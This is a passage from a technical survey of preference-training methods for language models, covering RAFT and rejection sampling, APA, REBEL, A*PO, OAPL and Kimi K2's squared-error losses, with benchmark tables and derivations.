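RAFT is weighted fine-tuning with a weight of 1 for each prompt's top-ranked response and 0 for the others. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round and made two passes over the selected responses. With $K = 32$ responses per prompt, a round generates 65,536 responses and trains on 2,048 of them.

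RAFT uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't need an adjustment like the one Dong and colleagues made for PPO, where they subtracted 4.82 from every reward to stabilise training. The scale of the rewards does matter if a team subtracts a KL penalty before ranking, because doubling the rewards then halves the relative size of the penalty.

Ranking all the responses in a batch together also lets score differences between prompts affect which responses are selected. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the top response per prompt selects one for every prompt, but taking the top five overall selects two for one prompt and none for another, whose best response scores only 0.6. Dong and colleagues mainly rank within prompts because their reward model was trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts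 aren't comparable.

In theory, repeating the round compounds the effect of selection. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a response from the current model scores at most $r$. The best of $K$ responses scores at most $r$ with probability $F(r)^K$. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution exactly, this probability would become $F(r)^{K^2}$ in the next round, so two rounds of best-of-4 would match a single round of best-of-16 with half as many samples. In the earlier example with four possible responses, the mean reward would rise from 1.0 to 2.08 after one round and 2.81 after two.

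Actual training falls far short of this. The best of $K = 8$ responses sampled from the starting model at temperature 1.0 had an average reward of 2.48, while single responses from the fully trained model averaged 2.14. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the second comes from held-out prompts and a lower temperature, but they suggest that the model learned only part of what the ranking selected.

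### How many responses per prompt

A larger $K$ gives a better training example for each prompt, with diminishing returns. If all rewards lie in an interval of width $B$, Dong and colleagues' bound on the average reward of the best response is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j \le K} r(x, y_j)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + B\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{2}}$$

The gain therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 8 responses to 32 raises the last term by only 29%. But the bound is too loose to predict actual gains, because from $K = 8$ upwards the last term is larger than $B$, which no gain can exceed. Assuming normally distributed rewards gives a more useful estimate. The best of 8 is then on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.77 and the best of 32 about 2.07.

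The measured gains also flattened. All three runs below used a temperature of 0.85 and started from a model with a reward of 0.772. The times and rounds come from separate runs at a temperature of 1.0:

| K | Test reward | Gain over starting model | Rounds to converge | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.180 | 1.41 | 15–18 | 5 |
| 16 | 2.251 | 1.48 | 10–12 | 6.05 |
| 32 | 2.329 | 1.56 | 10–12 | 7.05 |

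Quadrupling $K$ increased the gain by 11% and the training time by 41%. The time did not quadruple because runs with more responses per prompt needed fewer rounds. Dong and colleagues recommend the largest $K$ that the available compute allows. Given these figures, $K = 8$ is a reasonable choice for a first run.

Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and suggests training a second model on randomly chosen responses as a control. If the model trained on top-ranked responses does no better, the reward model isn't providing a useful signal on those prompts.

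### Sampling temperature and when to stop

A higher temperature makes the $K$ responses more varied but lowers their average quality. Dong and colleagues tested three temperatures. The last column gives the share of distinct words in 100-word segments, which was 0.597 for the starting model:

| Temperature | K | Best of K from starting model | Final test reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
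| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 0.581 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 0.588 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 0.605 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 0.611 |

With eight responses per prompt, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0 raised the reward of the first round's training examples by 0.93, but raised the final model's reward by only 0.055. At 0.7, the test reward was also much lower than the training reward, so some of the early gain didn't carry over to new prompts. Compared with the starting model, diversity fell at 0.7 and rose at 1.0.

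Dong and colleagues suggest using the highest temperature at which the selected responses are still coherent, and raising $K$ to make up for the reward lost at that temperature. They warn that a 7-billion-parameter model may produce random symbols if the temperature is too high.

The best temperature can also change during training, so *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, recommends readjusting it along the way. For a model that had already been through RLHF, the report found that a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3 was best for sampling 10 to 100 responses.

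Dong and colleagues considered a run converged when the reward stayed about the same for three rounds. Stopping earlier may be better, since in their tests with weaker reward models, true quality often began to fall at about the time the reward levelled off.

### RAFT and PPO on LLaMA-7B

For the main comparison, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 112,000 preferred responses from the same family of helpful-and-harmless data that Baheti and colleagues used for A-LoL. They then trained this model with RAFT and with PPO, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model that matched the human label on about 75% of validation pairs.

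They measured reward on 4,608 held-out prompts. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, on preferred responses that the model had not seen. A lower perplexity means that the model gives those responses a higher probability. Both RAFT models in this table used a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
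| Preferred responses in the dataset | 1.873 | – | 154.2 |
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

The paper's main table uses PPO with β = 0.1, and RAFT with $K = 32$ scores 0.217 higher than it in reward. RAFT's lead over the less constrained PPO run is smaller, about 0.13, and that run slightly outscored RAFT with $K = 8$. RAFT's advantage is more consistent in perplexity, where both RAFT models did better than both PPO runs.

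PPO is a more credible baseline here than in Baheti and colleagues' experiment, where it scored below plain supervised training. It raised the supervised model's reward by 1.3 points and outscored the preferred responses in the dataset. Dong and colleagues tried three values of β, two learning rates and two numbers of passes per batch, but left PPO's sampling settings at their defaults.

GPT-4 and seven people, who couldn't see which model had written which response, also compared the models on 100 prompts. Each cell shows wins, losses and ties for RAFT with $K = 32$:

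| Opponent | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 65 / 32 / 3 | 66 / 14 / 20 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 44 / 32 / 24 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 48 / 37 / 15 | 40 / 24 / 36 |

Human judges and GPT-4 both clearly preferred RAFT to the first PPO run. Against the second PPO run, humans favoured RAFT by 44 to 32, only about 1.4 standard errors from an even split. GPT-4 favoured RAFT much more strongly, perhaps partly because RAFT's responses were longer, although GPT-4 was told to ignore length.

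Dong and colleagues concede that RAFT may not outperform PPO for slight changes to the model, because supervised training changes the model substantially in the first rounds. In their plot of reward against perplexity, RAFT has the better trade-off only above a reward of about 1.85. Raising the reward from 0.772 to 1.85 covers more than 80% of PPO's gain with β = 0.1, so PPO remains competitive for much more than small adjustments.

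### Time and memory

On eight A40 GPUs, RAFT took between 5 and 7.05 hours, depending on $K$, and the fastest PPO configuration took about 8.7 hours. That configuration used β = 0.01, so it is not one of the two PPO runs in the quality comparisons.

The two methods also trained different parameters. RAFT updated the whole model, but PPO ran out of memory even at half precision, so Dong and colleagues used it to train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), a small set of added parameters. Each update takes less computation with adapters, so this difference probably doesn't explain RAFT's shorter training time. But the adapters may have limited the reward PPO could reach, and a RAFT run with the same adapters would have made the quality comparison fairer.

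RAFT loads one model at a time, while PPO needs four loaded at once, so RAFT also leaves memory for a better reward model. Dong and colleagues trained one with 13 billion parameters that reached 81.7% validation accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Their hardware had enough memory to use the larger model with RAFT but not with PPO. They used the smaller one for both methods, so the reported results don't include this potential benefit.

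The RAFT paper also argued that faster text generation would help RAFT more than PPO, because RAFT separates generation from training. That argument is weaker now that large online systems also separate the two, including the one described in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model trained for coding and agent tasks.

### Rejection sampling in released models

Developers usually call this kind of training "rejection sampling". Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training.

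Early versions of Llama 2's chat model used only rejection sampling for RLHF. Meta's team later added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampled checkpoint. For rejection sampling, they sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its selected responses. Dong and colleagues had tested the same idea on a smaller scale. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached a reward of 0.739 when trained on responses from LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.210 when trained on its own.

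Llama 2 is also an early example of a model losing a skill through selection. Up to the third version, each model trained only on samples from the one before it, and the third was worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added top-scoring samples from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem but give no figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the latest or most capable checkpoint and choosing among them with a reward model.

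Developers of reasoning models have since used rejection sampling mainly to turn the output of reinforcement learning into supervised training data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed it between two stages of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1*. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), they collected about 600,000 reasoning examples after the first stage, keeping only correct responses, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the score on a code-editing benchmark rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 74.0% to 78.1%. Accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge benchmark, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain in code editing to the added non-reasoning and software-engineering data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of selection.

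*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a vision-language model built for agents in the physical world. Its developers drew four responses per query from a model trained with reinforcement learning and kept about a million examples after filtering. They then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples and used it as the starting point for a second stage of reinforcement learning.

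The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) provides some direct evidence that the extra step helps. A model that went through a round of rejection sampling and a second phase of reinforcement learning averaged 62.24 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.37 for reinforcement learning alone. However, the first model also received more training.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) provides a cleaner test, in which two models went through an initial training stage, then rejection sampling, then DPO. Skipping rejection sampling lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.8% to 37.1%. For a 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79.0% after the first stage, skipping it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Rejection sampling may therefore matter less for a model that already does well on the task.

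The selection rule has also become more complex than choosing the highest reward. The pipeline in *GLM-4.5* (2025) removes repetitive and truncated responses, checks answers that have a known solution, uses reward models for subjective questions and verifies that tool calls follow the correct protocol. *GLM-4.5* also reports that dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved results in mathematics and science by 2% to 4%.

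Filters can still remove useful behaviour. *CacheRL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by calling tools. The 673 examples selected for answer quality averaged 1.5 tool calls, versus 8.1 in the original data, partly because the pool they came from had already excluded examples with more than five calls. Training on these examples alone reduced the agent's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. Training on both datasets restored the tool use and kept the better answers.

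Discarding whole responses is especially wasteful for long tasks, where a failed attempt may contain many correct steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of failed attempts to fix software. They kept these attempts in the training data but gave zero weight to the steps judged wrong. This improved the rate of solved problems by 3.7%, to 32.2%, while discarding failed attempts improved it by 2.4%. GLM-5's developers also keep faulty segments as context and exclude them from the loss.

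Some recent pipelines combine skills through on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on that text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate specialists with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged more than ten teachers into one model this way. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses distillation from several teachers. Like RAFT, this method trains on newly generated responses, but the teachers provide a signal for every token, whereas RAFT selects one response per prompt.

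### Spending more samples on harder prompts

RAFT draws the same number of responses for every prompt. In mathematics, where a program can check the answers, many implementations keep every correct response instead of only one, so easy problems supply more training examples than hard ones. With eight attempts per problem, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about seven correct solutions, while one with a 5% success rate yields none about two-thirds of the time.

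Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, choose the number of samples per prompt so as to reduce noise in the gradient. Suppose the model solves prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the gradient from a correct response has typical size $G_i$. With $n_i$ samples, the prompt contributes at most $G_i^2/(n_i p_i)$ to the variance. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum is smallest when

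$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

If the gradients are equally large, a problem with a 5% success rate gets about 4.2 times as many samples as one with a 90% success rate.

This rule alone would spend most of the budget on problems that the model can't solve or that have wrong answer keys. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty, with settings $\alpha > 0$ and $\kappa \geq 2$:

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha\, p_i^{\,1-\kappa}}}$$

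With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 2$, for example, the problem with a 5% success rate still gets 3.6 times as many samples as the easy one, but a problem with a 0.1% success rate gets slightly fewer than the easy one.

In practice, $p_i$ and $G_i$ are unknown. The method first draws a pilot set of 8 to 32 responses per prompt to estimate them, allocates the main budget, and repeats the estimate every ten training steps. Yao and colleagues applied it to GRPO and to RAFT++, a version of RAFT with PPO's importance weights and clipping. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

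| Model | Before training | RAFT++ | RAFT++, uneven budget | GRPO | GRPO, uneven budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The uneven budget clearly helped the smaller model but made almost no difference to the larger one's final accuracy. It also helped GRPO, so the benefit isn't specific to RAFT. On the smaller model, RAFT++ learned two to four times faster with the uneven budget. Yao and colleagues measured this speed-up in update steps, which leaves out the computation needed to generate the pilot samples, and in these runs the pilot was as large as the main budget.

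## Fitting token probabilities to advantages with APA and its successors

RAFT trains only on the highest-reward responses, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad one. APA (Zhu et al.) also trains in rounds but uses every token it samples. It uses squared error to fit the model to a target log-probability for each token. The target is above the reference model's log-probability if the token's advantage is positive and below it if the advantage is negative.

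### The loss

For a set $D$ of sampled tokens, each with the text that precedes it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{APA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \frac{A_t}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The target is the logarithm of the exponential optimum for a single token, with the normaliser $Z$ set to 1. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.20 and $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.05 gives a target probability of 0.33, and an advantage of −0.05 gives 0.12.

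For one token, the gradient of the loss is

$$-2\left(\frac{A_t}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The bracketed term acts like the weight in weighted fine-tuning, but it can be positive or negative. The log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so the update lowers the probability of a token with a negative advantage. Later updates also lower the probability of a token with a positive advantage if it has risen above its target. Positive weights can lower a token's probability only indirectly, by raising the probabilities of other tokens.

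The squared error, unlike a log-likelihood with a negative weight, can't fall below zero, so the loss stops lowering a poor token's probability once it reaches its target.

Multiplying the bracket by $\beta$ gives $A_t - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the advantage minus a penalty for drift. On a fresh batch, APA's first step is therefore almost the same as PPO's. They differ slightly because PPO includes its penalty in the reward, so each token's update also reflects drift at later tokens. From the second step on, PPO applies importance weights and clipping, which APA does not use.

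### One round of training

1. Sample responses from the current policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Compute an advantage for each token with a value network, as PPO does.
3. Make two passes over the batch, fitting the policy with the APA loss and the value network with its own squared error.
4. Discard the batch and sample again.

Zhu and colleagues made the value network a separate model, whereas many implementations add a small value head to the policy. APA therefore needs the same four models as PPO. It removes PPO's clipping ranges and adaptive KL controller but doesn't save memory.

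APA measures its targets from the original reference model, which stays frozen across all rounds. The targets still move somewhat, because the advantage of an early token depends on how the current policy would finish the response. AWR instead reweights the latest policy in each round, so its changes compound. In the example with four responses, ten exact rounds of AWR at $\beta = 1$ would end at the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, with nearly all the probability on D.

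### Testing the convergence theorem

According to the paper's convergence theorem for APA, if the model can represent the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the advantages stay fixed, any policy that minimises the loss over unlimited samples equals $\pi^*$ on every token that the sampling model can produce.

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the loss gives the average of $(\log Z)^2$, rather than zero as the proof concludes, because $\log \pi^*$ contains the term $-\log Z$, which the loss leaves out. This average is zero only if $Z = 1$ at every position. If the advantages are exact for the reference model, they average to zero under it, so $Z$ is 1 only when every advantage is zero and there is nothing to learn.

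The four responses show how large the error is if each one is a single token. At $\beta = 1$ the advantages are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the targets are 0.15, 0.30, 0.54 and 0.74. The targets add up to 1.73, so no model can match them all. If the samples always come from the reference model, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.13, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.30. The mean reward is then 1.80 at 0.29 nats, compared with 2.08 at 0.54 nats for $\pi^*$.

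Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the general form of this compromise. If $\rho$ is a response's new probability divided by its old one, then

$$\log \rho + \tau \rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

where $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the targets add up to more than 1, as they do here, $\tau$ is positive (about 0.30 in the example). For large advantages, $\rho$ then grows roughly in line with the advantage instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism and consider it useful, because it keeps a few lucky samples from dominating the update.

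A single target can also be impossible to reach. For the token with a probability of 0.20 and $\beta = 0.1$, any advantage above 0.16 sets a target greater than 1. The gradient then keeps pushing the token's probability up, however high it already is.

APA's frequent resampling makes the missing $Z$ less harmful than this suggests. At any one position, $\log Z$ is the same for every token, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the samples come from the current model. With fixed advantages and new samples after every update, training could settle at $\pi^*$ even though the loss there isn't zero. The theorem's conclusion is therefore more plausible for APA's short rounds than its proof. The error in $Z$ matters more the longer a model trains on the same responses.

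The restriction to tokens that the sampling model can produce also matters more in practice than in theory. A language model gives every token some probability, so the theorem formally covers all of them. But a batch contains only a few of the roughly 50,000 possible tokens at each position, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the others. The paper's finite-sample bound shrinks with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of samples, so it guarantees little about a large model.

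### Reward compared with PPO and AWR

The first test used StackExchange, a collection of questions and answers on which users vote. Zhu and colleagues converted the votes into scores for training the reward model. An answer with no upvotes scored −1. Any other answer scored the rounded base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, with an extra point if the questioner had accepted it.

They then trained LLaMA-7B with low-rank adapters, choosing settings that gave APA, PPO and AWR similar drift. APA quickly reached a higher reward than the other two, and AWR showed some instability with every group of settings. GPT-4 compared the models' answers in pairs, using the dataset's preferred answer as a guide, and favoured APA over both PPO and the supervised model.

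The other tests covered more models:

| Data | Models | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Pythia 125M, 1B and 6B | 3 | APA had the highest reward at all three sizes |
| Helpful and harmless | Dolly 7B | 2 | APA improved the model, PPO didn't, and AWR's reward fell at once |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-Neo 2.7B and a 6B model | 2 | APA gained more reward than PPO from the same number of samples |

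On the two smallest Pythia models, PPO's reward rose and then declined, while APA and AWR stayed stable. PPO was steadier at 6B. All these models had already undergone supervised or instruction fine-tuning, and in the Pythia runs only the last two layers were trainable.

APA's lead is consistent, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The reward curves come from the reward model used in training, so GPT-4's judgements on StackExchange are the only independent check on quality. PPO also ran mostly on a software library's default settings. In a 125M-model run without a KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, although it drifted much further. The results therefore support the claim that APA gains more reward for a given amount of drift, but they are weaker evidence that it can reach a higher reward overall.

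APA's one main setting, $\beta$, also needed some tuning. A value of 0.1 worked for the other models, but Zhu and colleagues raised it to 1 for Dolly to keep training stable.

### Why APA failed on fixed data

Zhu and colleagues also tried APA without generating new samples. They scored all the responses in the helpful-and-harmless dataset with the reward model and trained the 125M and 1B models on them, using one seed. They compared APA with AWR and implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), an earlier method for learning from a fixed dataset. APA failed. AWR did better than ILQL, but neither improved much on the earlier supervised training.

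Zhu and colleagues attribute APA's failure to distribution shift. The loss constrains the model only on text in the dataset, which differs from the text the model writes. When APA lowers the probability of a poor token, the lost probability goes to other tokens, possibly worse ones that the dataset doesn't contain. In normal training, the next round of samples would include those tokens and the loss would correct their probabilities, but this can't happen with fixed data. The missing $Z$ probably adds to the problem, since it no longer cancels when the samples don't come from the current model.

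AWR avoids the first problem because its weights are positive, so it directly makes only the responses in the dataset more likely. Fixed data also suits its derivation, because AWR then reweights the data only once and the weights don't compound.

A simpler explanation for AWR's small gain may be that the models had probably already trained on the preferred responses in this dataset and had little left to learn from them. Fixed data can still be useful after supervised training, since A-LoL beat further supervised training on the same family of data.

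### Two ways to deal with the normaliser

Later squared-error methods work with whole responses and take more care over $Z$. Taking the logarithm of the optimum and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

*REBEL* (regression to relative reward based RL; Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) removes the last term by sampling two responses to each prompt and subtracting one equation from the other. The model then has to match the difference between their rewards, so if one response scores 1 point higher, its log-ratio should be $1/\beta$ higher. REBEL needs no value network or clipping, and it replaces the reference model with the latest policy in every round. On a summarization task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it outperformed both PPO and DPO.

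The alternative is to estimate the term. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A\*PO. They use the fact that $Z$ is an average over the reference model's own responses:

$$V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

A\*PO estimates $Z$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over $N$ sampled responses to the prompt. The resulting soft value $V^*$ lies between the mean and maximum rewards. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ nears zero. For the four responses at $\beta = 1$, it is $\log 4.70 = 1.55$, compared with a mean reward of 1.0.

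Subtracting the higher baseline of 1.55 from the rewards corrects the targets to 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43, which add up to 1 and are exactly the optimal policy. Response B's reward equals the mean, so with a mean baseline its target is its current probability of 0.30. With the soft value as the baseline, its target is 0.17, because B is worse than what the optimal policy would usually write.

A\*PO first samples $N = 8$ responses per prompt from the reference model and computes $V^*$ once. It then trains on fresh samples, with only one response per prompt, fitting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to $r - V^*$. The reference model never changes. Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on MATH500:

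| Method | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | Hours for 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 50.8 | 62.8 | – |
| PPO | 57.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| REBEL | 57.8 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 14.7 |
| A\*PO | 57.8 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 11.0 |

A\*PO is about as accurate as the other methods but clearly faster, even counting the time spent sampling for its baseline. In a test with long reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with A\*PO averaged 21.6% on four competition sets after 49 hours, while PPO scored 21.5% after 88 hours and GRPO 21.0% after 90. A\*PO saves memory mostly compared with PPO and REBEL, since at 7B it used almost as much as GRPO. In the main comparison, GRPO sampled only two responses per prompt, which made its baseline very noisy.

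The samples for the baseline are also useful for filtering the training problems. If none of a problem's eight solutions is correct, the model is unlikely to learn from that problem. Dropping such problems cut training time by 28%, and accuracy was slightly higher.

### OAPL trains on old samples

OAPL (optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy) applies the same loss to responses that the current model did not write. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, developed it because large training systems are rarely fully on-policy anyway. Besides the lag in parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Most systems correct for this with importance weights, which add noise. OAPL instead makes the generating model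 the reference. The loss for each response is

$$\Big(r(x,y) - \hat V^*(x) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that generated the responses, and $\hat V^*$ is estimated from the group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. If $\hat V^*$ is exact, $\pi^*$ minimises this loss for any set of responses, so in principle the method does not need importance weights.

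Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One, the reference, generates groups of responses and stores them in a buffer, while the other trains on the buffer. After $L$ gradient steps, the trained copy replaces the reference and the buffer is emptied, so that every response in it comes from the current reference. The process then repeats. The original supervised model has no further role, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy near it.

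OAPL avoids some of the problems APA had with fixed data. There, APA trained on text from other sources but measured drift from its own starting model. In OAPL, the same model generates the responses and serves as the reference, each prompt has several responses to compare, and new samples are eventually added.

### OAPL against GRPO

Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on competition mathematics with groups of eight responses and $L = 50$. The GRPO baseline used responses at most one step old and importance weights to correct for the mismatch between the two copies. Over three runs, OAPL scored higher than GRPO on the 2025 AIME, HMMT and BRUMO competitions, both on single attempts and when one success in 5 or 10 attempts was enough to count a problem as solved. Training also remained stable with $L = 100$.

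OAPL kept its lead on average as the number of attempts increased. It outperformed the untrained model at every number of attempts from 1 to 256, which suggests that it did more than concentrate probability on answers the model already favoured. Unlike OAPL's outputs, GRPO's became much less varied during training.

The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for it and report no similar search for GRPO. For both methods, they used each run's best accuracy, which hides any later decline.

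The programming experiment used much older samples. The target was DeepCoder, a public 14-billion-parameter model that its developers trained with a modified GRPO. Ritter and colleagues started from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and trained in only two rounds:

1. Generate eight responses to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set, drop the prompts with no correct response, and make one pass over the rest.
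2. Generate new responses to 4,000 of the prompts with the resulting model, and make four passes over them.

The lag was 418 gradient steps. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, OAPL matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder for every number of attempts. OAPL used about 200,000 generated responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's responses had a lower length limit. Counting each of those as half a response lowers its total to about 580,000, so OAPL still used about a third as many.

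OAPL's parity with DeepCoder is a little less certain than the saving. Ritter and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the best of four OAPL checkpoints. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured.

*KARL*, a project that trains agents to search for and combine information, has since used OAPL on a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. *KARL* (2026) reports that a single round of training on a large fixed batch noticeably improved the model. The team could also reuse each batch to compare settings instead of generating new data for each run. *KARL* shares authors with the OAPL paper, so it shows that the method works at a larger scale but is not an independent replication.

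### Why OAPL uses two values of β

A\*PO and OAPL depart from their derivation by using one $\beta$ for the baseline and a much smaller one for the regression. OAPL uses 1 and 0.001, and Brantley and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.001 for A\*PO.

Suppose four of eight solutions to a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If both $\beta$ values were 0.001, the soft value would be 0.9993. Correct solutions would have an advantage of 0.0007 and wrong ones −0.9993, so nearly all of the training signal would lower the probability of wrong solutions and almost none would raise the probability of correct ones. With a baseline $\beta$ of 1, the soft value is 0.62 and the advantages are 0.38 and −0.62, which are far more balanced.

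But the targets become unreachable. Dividing 0.38 by 0.001 gives a target log-ratio of 380 nats for correct solutions. These already have half the probability, so their log-ratio, averaged over many samples, can't exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$. In practice, the loss acts mostly as a weighted log-likelihood with positive and negative weights and a slight pull towards the reference. The final model then depends largely on the number of steps and the learning rate, which the theory doesn't cover.

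Sakhi and colleagues give another reason for keeping the two $\beta$ values separate. With a single $\beta$ and a finite group, the estimate of $V^*$ is biased, and the targets add up to less than 1 on average. For the four responses at $\beta = 1$ with groups of two, the sum is 0.89. The model then has to overshoot its targets, and small errors in the advantages can have large effects. A larger $\beta$ in the baseline makes the method conservative again.

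Their experiments trained Qwen3-8B with groups of four. With a single $\beta$, OAPL collapsed at a lag of 32 steps when $\beta$ was small, and became unstable at lags of 128 and 256. Using the mean reward minus $\beta$ as the baseline kept training stable in all these tests. Ritter and colleagues' success at a lag of 418 is consistent with these results because they used two separate values of $\beta$. A team implementing OAPL from the formula alone could therefore easily get a version that fails.

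### Kimi K2 and the mean-reward baseline

Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, avoids the choice of a second $\beta$ by using the group's mean reward as its baseline. This is the limit of the soft value for a very large $\beta$. The five squared-error methods differ mainly in their reference and baseline:

| Method | Fits | Reference in the target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
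| APA | Tokens | Original model | Value network |
| REBEL | Pairs of responses | Latest policy, each round | None, since it cancels |
| A\*PO | Responses | Original model | Soft value, computed once |
| Kimi K2 | Responses | Latest policy, each round | Mean reward |
| OAPL | Responses | Generating model, replaced every $L$ steps | Soft value of each group |

Kimi K2's loss is close to APA's. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives both as a single loss from a squared estimate of the KL divergence, with the expected reward in place of $\log Z$.

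With this baseline, $\pi^*$ no longer minimizes the loss. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss equals the error in fitting $\pi^*$ plus a term proportional to the squared KL divergence from the sampling policy to the new one. The extra term keeps the new policy closer to the sampling policy, which is why exact fitting in the four-response example gives a mean reward of 1.80 instead of 2.08.

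Kimi K2 updates its reference policy between rounds, so a round that changes the policy only slightly can be followed by another that starts from the improved policy. Huang and colleagues prove that such training reaches a near-optimal policy, with the number of samples required depending on how often the starting model already generates the best responses. The mean baseline needs a larger $\beta$ to keep its bias small, and therefore more rounds. In their bounds, halving the remaining error takes about 11 times as many samples with the mean baseline and 8 times as many with REBEL.

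The proof covers simplified models that train only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and it treats each response as a single action. It also depends on replacing the reference, so it doesn't extend to APA or A\*PO, which keep the original.

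## Keeping training stable

Many papers recommend a supervised method because PPO is "unstable", but they use the word for four different problems. Runs with different random seeds may end at different scores. The loss may explode, or the reward may rise and then collapse. The model may also start writing nearly the same response every time.

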